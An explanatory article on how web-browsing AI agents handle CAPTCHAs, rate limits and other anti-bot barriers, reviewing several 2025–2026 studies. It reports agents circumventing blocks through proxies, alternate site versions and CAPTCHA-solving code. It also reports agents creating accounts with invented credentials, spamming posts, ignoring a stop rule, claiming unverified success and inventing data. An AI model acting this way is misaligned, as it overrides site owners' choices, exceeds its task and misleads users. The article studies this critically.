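# How web-browsing AI agents respond to anti-bot blocks, rate limits and other access barriers

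## How websites block automated visitors and what an agent can do next

A web agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions in a browser, or in a simpler web tool, to complete a user's task. Websites often block these programs. Suppose a user asks an agent for the price of a double room at a hotel next Friday. The agent opens the hotel's website and receives an almost empty page with the words "Access denied" and the status code 403, which means the server understood the request but will not fulfil it. The agent can give up, ask for help, try again, look for the price elsewhere or try to get around the block. It usually has to choose without knowing why it was blocked.

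AI agents commonly visit product and search pages. HUMAN Security, which sells bot protection, counts the agent requests that reach its customers' sites. According to Search Engine Journal's *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees*, 85% of those requests in October 2026 went to product and search pages and only 1.9% to checkout and payment pages. Online shops received about 60% of the total, followed by travel sites.

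### Who is at the door

Websites blocked automated visitors long before agents existed, and site owners designed many of today's barriers for other programs. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways that programs tied to language models visit a site.

A crawler is any program that fetches many pages automatically. Training crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot, download pages in bulk to build the datasets that models learn from. They run in data centres, and no user is waiting for the result. Some return several times a day to pages that change, and the load can knock a small site offline.

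When someone asks a chatbot a question, a fetcher requests one or a few pages and passes the text to the model. OpenAI's fetcher is called ChatGPT-User and Anthropic's is called Claude-User. Fetchers mostly run on the company's servers, though Search Engine Journal's *Complete Crawler List For AI User-Agents (Nov 2026)* (2026) notes that requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, come from users' own devices. Many fetchers retrieve only the raw page and cannot run its scripts. If a hotel's prices load by script after the visitor picks a date, such a fetcher won't get them even when nobody has blocked it.

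Agents in the full sense control a real browser. They run the page's scripts, click, type and, in recent systems, read the screen as an image. Some browsers run in a data centre, as with Anthropic's Claude-Agent. Others run on the user's own machine, where the agent may be a Chrome extension.

Where an agent runs affects what the site can observe. A request from a data centre is easy to recognise because it comes from a cloud or AI company's IP address, often through a freshly started browser without cookies or history. If the company publishes its addresses, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, the site can also easily verify that the request came from that company. An agent in the user's own browser connects from the household's address and carries the user's cookies and logins, so it looks very much like the user. To block it, the site has to find subtler signs than the address.

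### How much of the traffic is automated

Estimates run from about a third of web traffic to well over half, and much of the spread comes from what each company counts.

The best-known figure for bot traffic comes from Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for more than a fifth of the web. Bots made 57.4% of requests for web pages in June 2026, according to Observer's *Matthew Prince Wants Cloudflare to Gatekeep the Agentic Web* (2026). TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which uses the same public Cloudflare data, puts bots at 34.8% for that month and at a provisional 35.5% for July to September. The second figure is probably lower because it covers requests of every kind. When a person opens a page, the browser also requests its images, fonts and scripts, and each of those requests counts as human traffic, while many bots request only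 the page.

Neither number measures attention. The Indian Express' *Do AI bots now outnumber humans online?* (2026) points out that people still lead by time spent, and it quotes Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, calling the data "a bit messy". TechnologyChecker reports, for example, that the bot share jumped in the United States, Germany and Singapore on the same day, 24 September, which looks more like a change in how Cloudflare labels traffic than a change in behaviour.

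Security companies tend to report more bots. Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) puts automated traffic at 53% for 2025, up from 51% the year before. Imperva measures traffic to the applications it defends, where one would expect bots to gather. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (30 September 2026) also attributes more than half of the traffic to sites on its network to automation, and identifies agents as the fastest-growing part.

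AI agents that browse for a person are a small but fast-growing source of web traffic. Packer (2026), in *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, counted 9.8 million visitors over 30 days and classed 44% as bots but only 0.2% as such agents. Packer sells agent detection and so has no commercial reason to understate the number, although a count like this will miss any agent it mistakes for a human. Fortune (2026) reports HUMAN Security figures showing that traffic from agents that click and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year. Growth that large usually means the starting point was close to zero. In the same figures, training crawlers still account for 67.5% of AI-driven traffic.

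An agent looking for a room price is rare among automated visitors, most of which are crawlers, and it encounters sites that have become much less open to crawlers. TechnologyChecker finds that sites answered 37.3% of crawler requests with an error in the 400 range in the third quarter of 2026, up from 14.4% a year earlier.

### The checks a request may meet

An access barrier is any software or stated rule that a site uses to refuse a visit, slow it down or put conditions on it. Few sites use all of the barriers below, but the hotel's site could. They are described roughly in the order a request would reach them.

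Robots.txt, a convention dating from 1994, is a text file in which a site states which automated visitors may fetch which pages. Software can check it before loading any page, but an ordinary browser does not, so an agent sees the file only if its software fetches it. The file is a request and cannot detect or block visitors. AI companies disagree on whether it applies to visits that a user has asked for. According to PPC Land, OpenAI and Perplexity say it may not, because a person started the visit, and Google says in its documentation that its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file. Anthropic says all three of its bots respect it.

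Next, the site can check the reputation of the internet address a request comes from, a score based on who owns the address and what traffic it has sent before. A request from an address with a poor score gets a 403 error or a connection that never completes. This is a blunt form of enforcement, because it can block an address for traffic sent by neighbouring addresses or previous users, and because operators can change addresses. Some use residential proxies, which route traffic through household connections so that it does not appear to come from a data centre.

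When a visitor's software sets up an encrypted connection to a site, it sends an unencrypted message listing the encryption methods it supports. Fayolle and colleagues explain that the content and order of this list are often characteristic of a particular program. A site can therefore notice when a visitor claims to be Chrome but doesn't open a connection the way Chrome does. The agent gets no sign of this check unless the site then refuses it.

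Each request includes a user-agent string, the text with which a browser or crawler identifies itself. The site compares this string with a list of unwelcome names and returns a 403 error if it finds a match. This filter blocks only crawlers whose operators identify them honestly, such as GPTBot, because a program that presents itself as an ordinary browser doesn't match the list.

A rate limit caps how many requests one address or account may make in a given time. The site temporarily refuses requests above the cap, usually with status code 429, and sometimes gives a time after which the visitor may try again. An agent that has made only two requests can still reach the limit if it shares an address with many other agents.

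Once the page begins to load, its scripts can examine the browser. They collect traits such as software versions, screen size, installed fonts and plugins, which together form a browser fingerprint. Sites can use the fingerprint to recognise a returning device, but inconsistencies in it are more useful for catching bots. For example, a browser might report running on a common laptop but lack the fonts that come with that laptop. The visitor cannot see this check, only how the site acts on the result.

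Silent risk scores are also based on behaviour. Recent versions of Google's reCAPTCHA use cursor movements, cookies, device history and browsing habits, and Cloudflare's Turnstile makes a similar estimate from the browser and device. The site receives an estimate of how likely the visitor is to be human and decides how to respond to a poor result. It may refuse access, show a puzzle, or load the page but reject the form without saying so. An agent searching for a hotel, for example, might then see no rooms.

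A CAPTCHA is a visible challenge in which the visitor must read distorted letters, sort pictures or tick a box beside the words "I'm not a robot". The site observes the answer and often how the visitor gives it. The page will not open until the visitor passes, so a CAPTCHA keeps machines out as long as the test is hard for them, which many older tests no longer are. Unlike the silent checks, a CAPTCHA has wording that leaves little doubt that the site wants to keep automated visitors out.

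A site that uses proof-of-work, for example through the free program Anubis, sends the visitor's browser a small computation and serves the page once it receives the correct result, regardless of who the visitor is. An agent in a full browser only has to wait briefly. A crawler that wants ten million pages may have to repeat the computation for each one, which slows it down and uses more electricity. Proof-of-work therefore makes large-scale crawling more expensive but doesn't stop visitors that can complete the computation. According to Anubis's documentation, sites should combine it with stronger methods.

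The last barriers are logins and paywalls. The site checks for an account or a subscription, and an agent without one sees a login form or an article that breaks off. Logins are effective, with the large exception that an agent in the user's own browser may already be logged in as the user. Paywalls vary in effectiveness because some sites keep the text on the server, while others send it to the browser and cover it up. A newer kind of paywall is meant for machines. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes Cloudflare's Pay per Crawl, which sends a "payment required" notice to any recognised crawler that has not agreed to pay. The notice uses status code 402, which the web's designers reserved for such a purpose in 1992 but which hardly anyone then used.

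The hotel request may well meet none of these barriers. Rijo (2026), in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*, reports that DataDome, another seller of bot protection, sent ten kinds of automated test visitor to 21,491 popular sites, and 65.3% of the sites let all ten through. DataDome profits from alarm about this, but TechnologyChecker's own survey also suggests that strong protection is uncommon. It detects a bot-defence product on about 19% of 29.9 million business domains, and suspects that most of these are just a CAPTCHA on a contact form. Even where a site has defences, an agent may get through, as some of those that Fayolle and colleagues tested in early 2026 got past every mechanism in the study.

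### Why a block is ambiguous

Return to the page with "Access denied" on it. At least four different events could have produced it.

When a hotel's website returns a 403 error to an agent, the cause may be a fault, such as a firewall change that blocks many visitors by mistake. The site may be applying a temporary limit and reporting it with the wrong code, or it may have mistaken an agent checking one price for a scraper. Or the hotel may have decided that it does not want agents on its site. The sensible response depends on the cause. The agent can try again later if the cause is a fault or a temporary limit, and the user could perhaps sort out a misclassification. If the refusal is deliberate, the agent should accept it. But the agent can rarely identify the cause from the error code and a line of text.

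Aggregate error rates are also an imprecise measure of blocking. SEOmator's *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (2026) finds that in September 2026 crawlers got an error in the 400 range for 38.1% of their requests, but a 403 for only 23.8%. The remaining 14 points are other errors, including those for pages that no longer exist. TechnologyChecker's tables count every error in the 400 range as a block, which overstates how often sites refuse requests. Even a 403 does not show whether the site's owner meant to block that kind of visitor.

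Websites sometimes block bots without returning an error. Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth, for example, leads suspected bots into machine-written decoy pages meant to waste their time. An agent that ends up there gets no sign that it has been blocked, and could in principle give its user a price taken from a decoy page.

Marro and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the tools websites use. A firewall can block a visitor but offers no standard way to state what the visitor may do, so agents have to guess. Site owners cannot easily tell a useful agent from a harmful scraper, and many respond with blanket 403s, CAPTCHAs and strict rate limits for anything that looks automated. Marro and colleagues propose a file similar to robots.txt, called agent-permissions.json, that lists permitted actions. A site could allow an agent to follow any link, limit it to ten posts an hour, and require a person's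 approval before certain clicks. A travel site could let agents check which seats are free but not pay for one without human supervision.

The proposal would resolve much of the uncertainty for agents whose makers want to comply. It would have no effect on other agents, a limit stated in the proposal, and sites funded by advertising have little reason to invite visitors who never look at adverts. Some site owners can already set more specific rules themselves. Since July 2026, Cloudflare customers have been able to set separate rules for search, agent and training bots, using options introduced in *Your site, your rules* (2026). A block from a site that uses these options is more likely to be deliberate, but the agent cannot see the settings.

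### Five responses

Faced with the refusal, the agent has five broad options.

- It can stop and report. The user learns that the hotel's site refused the visit and that there is no price.
- It can hand over, which means that it pauses and asks the user to deal with the barrier, for instance by solving the CAPTCHA or logging in, and then carries on.
- It can retry, repeating the same request in the hope that the trouble has passed. How often and after what wait makes the difference between patience and a nuisance.
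- It can take a respectful fallback, a different route to the user's goal that leaves the barrier standing. It might look the room up on a booking site that accepts agents, or find the hotel's telephone number.
- It can circumvent the barrier, that is, take a route that defeats a measure meant to exclude it. Giving a false name in the user-agent string, moving to a residential proxy after an address block and solving a CAPTCHA meant for humans all belong here.

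Stopping is the safest of these options for the site and the least useful to the user. The agent also has to tell the user that it was blocked, because supplying a plausible room price from memory instead would not help them.

Respectful fallbacks are harder to tell from circumvention than the list suggests, because the same act can be either. Cloudflare has suggested that whether a visitor is a bot or a human matters less to a site than whether the visit is part of an attack, whether a crawler's load is in proportion to the visitors it sends back, whether a particular customer would plausibly connect from a new country, or whether somebody is gaming the adverts. A barrier can address any of these concerns, and whether going elsewhere counts as circumvention depends on which one it addresses.

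When a hotel's site blocks an agent, whether the agent can reasonably switch to another site depends on why the hotel blocked it. If the hotel was trying to reduce load on its servers, switching is harmless and even helpful, and it hardly matters whether the agent uses a booking service or a stored copy of the hotel's page. If the hotel wanted to keep its pages away from AI systems, a booking service to which it supplies its rates is still fine, but a stored copy gives the agent what the hotel had withheld. If the block was there to protect the user's account after a login from an unfamiliar country, trying to reach the same account through another site, such as the hotel chain's partner site, defeats that protection.

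Whether a retry is harmless also depends on why the request failed. Retrying after a fault does no harm, but retrying on an overloaded server adds to the load that the limit was meant to reduce. Handing a check over to the user can also bypass a site's restrictions. If the user ticks the box and the agent then continues, that satisfies a site that only requires a real person behind the visit, but it circumvents the block on a site that doesn't allow automation.

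An agent seldom knows which of these purposes a block serves, but it can favor actions that are acceptable under all of them. When it is looking for a hotel price, it can usually tell the user that the site refused access and look for a seller that publishes the rate with the hotel's consent.

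## Five models blocked by a CAPTCHA on Expedia

In *BrowserArena*, University of Pennsylvania researchers Anupam, Brown and colleagues (2025) made an early attempt to count what agents do at a barrier. They sent five language models to the travel site Expedia, which presented a CAPTCHA, and recorded what each one tried. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from the first four months of 2025. Newer models have long since surpassed them, so the results describe an early generation of agents.

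### From user complaints to a test

BrowserArena is a website for comparing agents. A user types in a task, two randomly chosen models attempt it, and the user votes for the better attempt. Anupam and colleagues recruited participants through the survey platform Prolific and kept 109 usable responses from 98 people. One participant asked the agents to find the last train of the day from Cardiff Central to Barry Docks. The agents wrote down a goal before every step, so participants could also mark each step as correct or incorrect and explain what had gone wrong.

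The researchers then sorted this feedback with two automated methods. With one, they found CAPTCHA or verification failures in 15 of 218 records (6.9%). The other produced 29 hits under a broader heading that also covered Cloudflare checks and throttling. CAPTCHAs recurred but were not the main problem, and repeated parsing errors appeared in 51 records.

Later studies found similar results for ordinary browsing and worse ones for transactions. *BrowserForge* (2026) reports that 9 of 100 sampled runs by a small agent ended at an access wall, which the agent recognised but could not get past. In *ClawBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks on live websites, such as placing orders and applying for jobs. They read 26 failed runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found an anti-bot wall in eight.

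Agents got stuck in two of the runs behind the BrowserArena complaints. One was searching Google for the typing game TypeRacer when it met Google's CAPTCHA, which it failed five times in a row. The other opened Amazon's list of best-selling fiction and got a throttling error, meaning the site was limiting requests. Over the next two steps it refreshed the page and tried again to extract the content, but the error persisted. The Amazon agent was retrying, while the Google agent was attempting circumvention, because it kept trying to pass a test meant for humans. Both accounts come from a language model's summaries of what the participants wrote, which don't include the models' names.

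The researchers used Expedia because it showed a CAPTCHA nearly every time on their system. They assembled 220 tasks, 20 from templates written by people and 200 written by GPT-4.1. A typical task was to find the cheapest hotel in Houston for certain dates. The generated tasks involved only searching and reading, not booking, and included the words "on Expedia" so that the agent would look for that site.

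All five models ran in BrowserUse, an open-source library that lets a language model operate a browser. BrowserUse gives the model a list of the page's elements and, if the model can read images, a screenshot. R1 cannot read images, so it worked without screenshots. The model then picks from a fixed set of actions, such as clicking, typing, waiting or opening an address in a new tab. Because all the models used the same software, differences in behaviour should come mostly from the models.

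The menu had no action for asking the user for help, so no agent could hand over the CAPTCHA. An agent could end a task and report failure, but the description of that action mentions failure only for the last permitted step. This may have encouraged agents to keep trying when they would otherwise have stopped.

Anupam and colleagues read some of the logs and listed the ways agents tried to get past the CAPTCHA. They had o4-mini look for any they had missed, and the final list had 14 strategies. They then used o4-mini to check the logs of all 1,100 runs and mark each strategy as present or absent in each run.

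### What the agents tried

The table shows ten of the 14 strategies. Each figure is the percentage of the 220 tasks in which the judge found the strategy, and one run can count towards several rows. The second column, which is not part of the study, groups the strategies by kind of response.

| Strategy | Kind of response | Claude 3.7 | o4-mini | R1 | Llama 4 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
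| Search Google for other links to Expedia | Ordinary navigation or retry | 77.27 | 100.00 | 94.55 | 61.36 | 42.73 |
| Open a direct link | Ordinary navigation or retry | 60.91 | 97.73 | 81.82 | 69.55 | 25.45 |
| Open the site in a new tab | Retry or circumvention | 12.27 | 60.45 | 52.27 | 69.55 | 4.55 |
| Reload the page | Retry | 1.82 | 3.64 | 27.73 | 12.27 | 9.09 |
| Switch to another website | Respectful fallback | 60.00 | 5.00 | 31.82 | 22.73 | 15.45 |
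| Google's cached copy | Depends on the block's purpose | 0.00 | 45.45 | 1.82 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Internet Archive | Depends on the block's purpose | 0.00 | 3.64 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Mobile version of Expedia | Circumvention | 0.00 | 58.64 | 5.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Expedia's site for another country | Circumvention | 0.00 | 29.09 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Public proxy | Circumvention | 0.00 | 1.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

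Claude 3.7 switched to another website in 60% of tasks and hardly ever looked for an unguarded way into Expedia, while o4-mini switched in only 5% and otherwise kept looking for a version of Expedia that would open. Only o4-mini tried the Internet Archive, which stores old copies of web pages, or a public proxy, a server that fetches a page on someone else's behalf. It did so rarely, in eight tasks (3.64%) and three tasks (1.36%) respectively.

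R1 reloaded the page in 27.73% of tasks, more than twice as often as any other model. Fayolle and colleagues also saw an agent called Skyvern reload a blocked page in what looked like an endless loop.

Of the fallbacks in the table, switching to another website most clearly respects the block, because the agent doesn't try to get past the CAPTCHA. It may still fail the user, who asked for a price on Expedia. If the user just wants a cheap room in Houston, a price from another travel site will probably do, as long as the agent names the site, but it won't help someone comparing Expedia with a competitor. The study does not record whether agents disclosed the switch.

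Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which switching sites did not help. They asked the model GLM-5 to apply for a flat in Toronto on the property site Zillow, which showed it a check that visitors were human. GLM-5 correctly identified the check as protection against bots but tried several times to get past it, then moved to a different rental site. It got as far as typing a search there and did not submit an application.

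Agents in other systems have kept trying a blocked site far more often than Claude 3.7 did. *SCOPE* (2025), an analysis of more than 1.5 million lines of agent logs, reports over 180 cases where an agent used up its retries on a blocked site without trying another source. The browsing component in that system ran on GPT-4.1 and had at most five steps for each part of a task, which left few steps for trying another source.

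Using a public proxy is the clearest circumvention, because the blocked agent sends its request through someone else's server. Anyone may visit the mobile and foreign versions of Expedia. Visiting them counts as circumvention here because the judge's definitions cover only attempts to find an unblocked version of a site that has just refused the agent. Opening a new tab is harder to classify. It looks like a plain retry, but the definition mentions avoiding cookies from the earlier visit, and the percentages don't show whether an agent intended that.

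Whether using a stored copy counts as circumvention depends on what the CAPTCHA was for, as in the earlier hotel example. Either way, an old copy is unlikely to have accurate hotel prices for next week.

None of the 14 strategies covers stopping, so an agent that saw the CAPTCHA and immediately told the user would score zero on every measure of what it did next. Gemini 2.5 Pro's percentages add up to about one strategy per task, compared with 4.5 for o4-mini. Gemini may have stopped sooner when blocked, but its runs may also have broken down for technical reasons, since it had recorded failures on 50 of 100 questions in a separate trivia test.

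### Whether more attempts mean more success

Anupam and colleagues' data do not support their suggestion that o4-mini is better than the other models at getting around CAPTCHAs. They base that suggestion on the wide range of strategies o4-mini used.

The main problem with the Expedia test is that it counted attempts and gave no figure for how often any model reached a page of results. A long list of strategies could just as well come from an agent that keeps failing, since an agent whose first strategy works doesn't need another. *Broken Gates (2026)* measured success by giving each agent 20 attempts at logging in to protected test websites and checking the final page by hand, without relying on the agent's own account.

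The two most common strategies, searching Google and typing in Expedia's address, may not be reactions to the CAPTCHA. The tasks were worded so that agents would look for Expedia, and these are the usual ways to find it. An agent that searched for Expedia, met the CAPTCHA and gave up could easily have been counted as using search as a strategy. Without those two strategies, o4-mini's average falls from 4.5 per task to about 2.6 and Claude's falls from 2.1 to about 0.8, while R1 comes second at 1.7. So o4-mini did try more strategies than the others, but fewer than the full table shows.

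Another weakness is that o4-mini was both one of the models tested and the judge. As judge, it was told that Expedia often uses CAPTCHAs and asked which avoidance strategies the agent had used, which could lead it to label ordinary behaviour as avoidance. Several definitions also depend on the agent's motive. For example, o4-mini labelled R1 as waiting for random lengths of time to escape bot detection in 25.91% of tasks, but an agent waiting for a slow page might look much the same.

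Anupam and colleagues don't report checking these labels by hand. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which also used a language model to search agent logs, did include a manual check of a sample of the flagged logs. The only evidence on o4-mini's judgement in BrowserArena comes from a different task, judging which of two agents had done better. It agreed with the original users 58% of the time, while a majority vote of new human raters agreed with them 63.2% of the time. Noticing that an agent opened the Internet Archive should be easier than judging which agent did better, so the figures for concrete actions are probably more reliable than those for waiting or opening a new tab.

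Claude 3.7 might also have behaved differently on a site whose content was unavailable elsewhere. Many companies sell the same flights and hotel rooms as Expedia, so an agent that gives up on Expedia has obvious alternatives. The researchers acknowledge that their results depend on the agent software, and that another set-up might meet CAPTCHAs on different tasks.

Later evidence does little to support the inference. Zhang and colleagues ran eight newer models on 153 tasks and counted the browser actions in each run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took a median of 64 actions in successful runs and 120 in failed ones. Gemini 3 Flash took 45 and 74. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the extra actions in failed runs to agents retrying in loops at anti-bot walls.

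An agent that takes many actions on a website is often stuck, but the extra attempts may not have caused the failures, because difficult tasks also take more actions. Giving up early doesn't work well either. GPT-5.4 averaged only 13 actions and completed 6.5% of the tasks.

It is also debatable whether agents should be good at getting around CAPTCHAs. Researchers have often counted a CAPTCHA as a failure when scoring agents, which rewards agents that get through. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), a proposal for more consistent testing, calls it "both unrealistic and ethically problematic" to expect agents to bypass CAPTCHAs on their own. On that view, Claude's 60% is the better result, at least where the agent told the user that it had gone elsewhere.

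### Reports of success

An agent that can't get past a barrier can still be useful if it reports the failure. Anupam and colleagues have some evidence on this from the BBC's website, where a privacy banner covers part of the page until the visitor dismisses it. The banner can stop an agent much as an anti-bot block does, though it isn't meant to exclude bots.

Each model received 80 tasks, mostly about finding headlines, and o4-mini again judged the logs. R1 never detected the banner, yet it marked 53.75% of tasks as complete, the highest rate of the five. Claude 3.7 detected the banner every time and marked 2.5% of tasks as complete, while o4-mini detected it in 91.25% of tasks and marked 23.75% as complete.

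Anupam and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that R1 consistently misleads users about closing the banner. The judge recorded a task as complete whenever the agent said it was, and the study reports no check of whether the answers were right. Some of R1's 43 claims of success could be true, because it worked from the page's elements rather than a screenshot, and headlines hidden behind a banner may still be readable in the page's code. R1 also never detected the banner, so it is odd to say that it misrepresented closing it. The result does show that an agent can report success without detecting an obstacle on the page, so its report should not be treated as proof.

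In a less ambiguous case from *SCOPE*, agents that could not open the files or addresses they needed sometimes invented their contents. In one log, an agent proposed to "assume" what the applicants' data contained. Agents that did this then gave confident final answers based on the invented contents, and a user who saw only the answer would have no reason to suspect that the agent had never read the source.

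### What newer models do

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the Expedia test on newer models. The closest later study is *AgentHeal* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 models, most of them from 2026, on nine kinds of barrier, including CAPTCHAs, paywalls, rate limits and rules against bots.

Liu and colleagues' design fixes several of BrowserArena's weaknesses. They built 225 tasks in an artificial web, each with three versions. In the first, the page opens normally. In the second, the page is blocked, but a legitimate copy or another edition exists elsewhere, such as in a web archive. In the third, the agent can find at most misleading look-alikes, and the right response is to report the block or ask the user for help. An agent therefore can't pass all three versions by always answering or always stopping. They also added 180 barriers recorded from real websites.

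They also scored compliance, failing any run in which the agent solved a human-verification test, read text hidden behind a paywall, ignored robots.txt or gave a false identity. In the main experiment they didn't tell the agents about these rules, because they thought an agent should respect a site's restrictions by default. They counted using archived copies as legitimate, though some site owners would be stricter.

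In the artificial web, agents' average success rate fell from 89.4% without barriers to 43.7% with them. Agents broke the access rules in 11.0% of runs there and in 17.7% of runs on the recorded websites.

The models behaved very differently from one another, which the averages don't show. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a legitimate alternative in only 27.6% of the artificial tasks that had one, but it responded correctly in 88.0% of the tasks without one and had the lowest violation rate in the artificial web, 5.5%. MiniMax-3.1-Flash found alternatives more often, in 42.7% of cases, but it reported honestly in only 19.1% and broke the rules in 42.1% of runs on the recorded websites.

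In Zhang and colleagues' logs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used part of its budget writing a program to solve a CAPTCHA on Overleaf, a site for writing documents. So although this contrast may resemble the one between Claude 3.7 and o4-mini, it doesn't show that Anthropic's models are generally more restrained.

Liu and colleagues also offer a better test of whether persistence helps. In tasks with no legitimate alternative, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averaged more than 37 steps, many of them useless retries. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged fewer than ten steps whether or not an alternative existed. In the artificial tasks that had a legitimate alternative, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash found it 52.0% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 48.7%, so the much more persistent model was only slightly more successful.

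Unlike the agents in BrowserArena, these agents had an action for asking the user. Liu and colleagues say that agents rarely asked the user for help, even when only the user could unlock the page, but don't give a separate rate for this.

This study also has limits. Its barriers never lift during a run, so retrying never works, whereas some blocks on the live web do clear. GPT-6 Luna was both a tested model and the judge, as o4-mini had been. This should matter less than it did with o4-mini, because Liu and colleagues used the record of requests to identify rule-breaking and the source of each answer. They also report more than 95% agreement between the judge and human experts on a sample of the results.

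In another experiment, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash received the access rules in advance and a checklist for its final report. Its violation rate in the artificial web fell from 11.0% to 8.3%, and its honest-reporting rate rose from 68.4% to 82.7%.

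## Which defences stopped agents in two tests of 2026

The Expedia test counted what agents tried at a barrier but not whether it worked. In 2026 two university groups measured how often agents got through by building websites with common defences and sending agents to them. Because the researchers owned the sites, they could check on the server whether an agent had got in.

### Ten websites with a clock

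Fayolle and colleagues, who work at French universities and research institutes, built ten almost identical websites. Each showed a large clock, some text and a form for publishing a post. One site had no defence, seven had one type each, and two combined several.

The agent had to open the site, enter a first name, a last name and some text in a form, and submit it. The page showed an identifier that changed with every visit. A visit counted as a success only if the form arrived with the right identifier and the cookie that the site had set at the start, so an agent couldn't succeed by reading a stored copy of the page or by claiming to have submitted the form. A visit also counted as a failure if the agent passed the defence but filled in the form wrongly. Crawl4AI, which is closer to a crawler than an agent, only had to read the identifier.

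The researchers started 1,449 visits between 28 January and 24 February 2026. People and ordinary programs made 370 of them, for comparison, and six agents made the other 1,079. The agents were OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome, Crawl4AI, BrowserUse, ChatGPT Agent and Skyvern. Several ran with more than one model or mode, making 16 set-ups in all.

The table shows how many set-ups got through each defence at least once. The simple downloaders fetch pages without a browser, and the scripted browsers follow a fixed program with no language model.

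| Defence | Simple downloaders (of 3) | Scripted browsers (of 3) | Agent set-ups (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | 2 | 3 | 16 |
| User-agent filter | 2 | 3 | 16 |
| Anubis (proof-of-work) | 0 | 3 | 16 |
| Turnstile | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Cloudflare's free bot-blocking tools | 3 | 3 | 13 |
| reCAPTCHA v3 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| Prosopo CAPTCHA | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| robots.txt, user-agent filter, Prosopo and Anubis together | 0 | 0 | 4 |
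| robots.txt, user-agent filter, Turnstile and Cloudflare's tools together | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Robots.txt and the user-agent filter stopped only Scrapy, a downloader that obeys robots.txt by default. The other two downloaders never requested the file. Both defences relied on lists of known bots, which may not have included the 16 agent set-ups, so these results do not show that all 16 defied the site's wishes.

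Having a language model helped most clearly against Turnstile. Turnstile stopped all three scripted browsers, which had no instructions for its challenge, but 14 of the 16 agent set-ups got through. Anubis let both groups through.

Cloudflare's free tools let in even the simple downloaders. Fayolle and colleagues found in their logs that the tools were running but blocked only traffic from known data centres. The downloaders had connected from university addresses, which have a good reputation. The same programs might well have been blocked if they had run on a rented server in a data centre.

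Prosopo, an open-source CAPTCHA with a verification button, was the most effective single defence. Fayolle and colleagues also conclude that combining defences blocks most automated tools, but the same four set-ups passed both their open-source combination and Prosopo alone. The Cloudflare combination stopped six set-ups, including one that had passed each of its parts separately, though a single extra failure could be chance.

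OpenClaw passed every defence with both models it used, and so did Claude for Chrome with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Fayolle and colleagues write that these agents "reliably bypass all protections", but their table can't show reliability because it records a pass after a single success. Claude for Chrome made 124 visits across two models and ten sites, an average of about six per model and site, and one success in six visits would be recorded the same way as six.

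### Twenty refusals and a pass

Claude for Chrome was recorded as passing Prosopo's CAPTCHA, but it also refused to solve it in 20 attempts, citing safety guidelines against bypassing checks that a visitor is human. The researchers' prompt had told it to follow the on-screen instructions as a person would.

The pass and the refusals don't conflict because they come from different attempts. The extension solved Prosopo at least once with Sonnet 4.5, and one success was enough for a pass. When the normal prompt failed, the researchers used a second version that permitted bypass techniques, and the success may have come from that version. They don't report which prompt produced each pass, or how the 20 refusals divide between Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

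A rough estimate suggests that Claude for Chrome refused on at least about half of its visits to the two sites that used Prosopo. The estimate assumes that each refusal was a separate visit and that the extension's 102 visits with the normal prompt were spread evenly across sites, so that about 20 went to these two. It also counts all 22 visits with the second prompt, the most that could have gone there.

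OpenClaw used the same two Claude models and made almost as many visits (114), but Fayolle and colleagues report that it refused only once. The software and instructions around the model probably explain the difference. Developers set their own rules on CAPTCHAs, and a model may receive different instructions in its developer's own product than in OpenClaw.

The researchers recorded refusals as "blocked", the label they also used when a defence kept an agent out. This makes Prosopo look stronger than it was. For example, they recorded Claude for Chrome with Opus 4.5 as "blocked" by Prosopo. Fayolle and colleagues say that it found the right place to click but failed to click it, though some of the 20 refusals may also have come from that model. A site owner who wants to know whether a CAPTCHA will stop an agent needs to distinguish refusals from failures, because a refusal protects the site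 only from agents whose developers chose to make them refuse.

### Carrying on after the time limit

The prompt included a clear rule that an agent should stop and answer "BLOCKED" if it did not get access within 15 seconds or after one retry, but some agents carried on.

Besides the endless reloading described earlier, Skyvern sometimes responded to Prosopo by going to Prosopo's own website and entering invented credentials to create an account, apparently to get into the test site. In other runs, it kept publishing posts on the test site and never finished.

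ChatGPT Agent had trouble with Turnstile, which left the page in a "verifying" state without ever refusing the agent outright. Sometimes the agent gave up. At other times it visited the researchers' other test sites and clicked buttons there, as if a less protected site could give it access to the protected one, but this didn't work.

These responses are more serious than ordinary retries. Reloading a page wastes a little of the site's capacity, but creating an account with false details involves a company the user never mentioned. Endless posts on a real forum would be spam that its moderators would have to remove. ChatGPT Agent's detour did no harm because the same researchers owned all the sites, but on the open web a neighbouring site might belong to someone else.

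The study doesn't count these behaviours or trace their causes, so it shows only that they can happen. Fayolle and colleagues, who watched the runs and were ready to stop them, say that agents left the controlled sites only in "extremely rare cases".

Skyvern's design is one possible cause. A planner breaks up the task, an actor carries out the steps, and a validator checks the result. If the validator keeps finding that no post has appeared, the system may keep making new plans, whatever the prompt says about stopping. A limit enforced by the software would be safer than relying on the model to follow an instruction.

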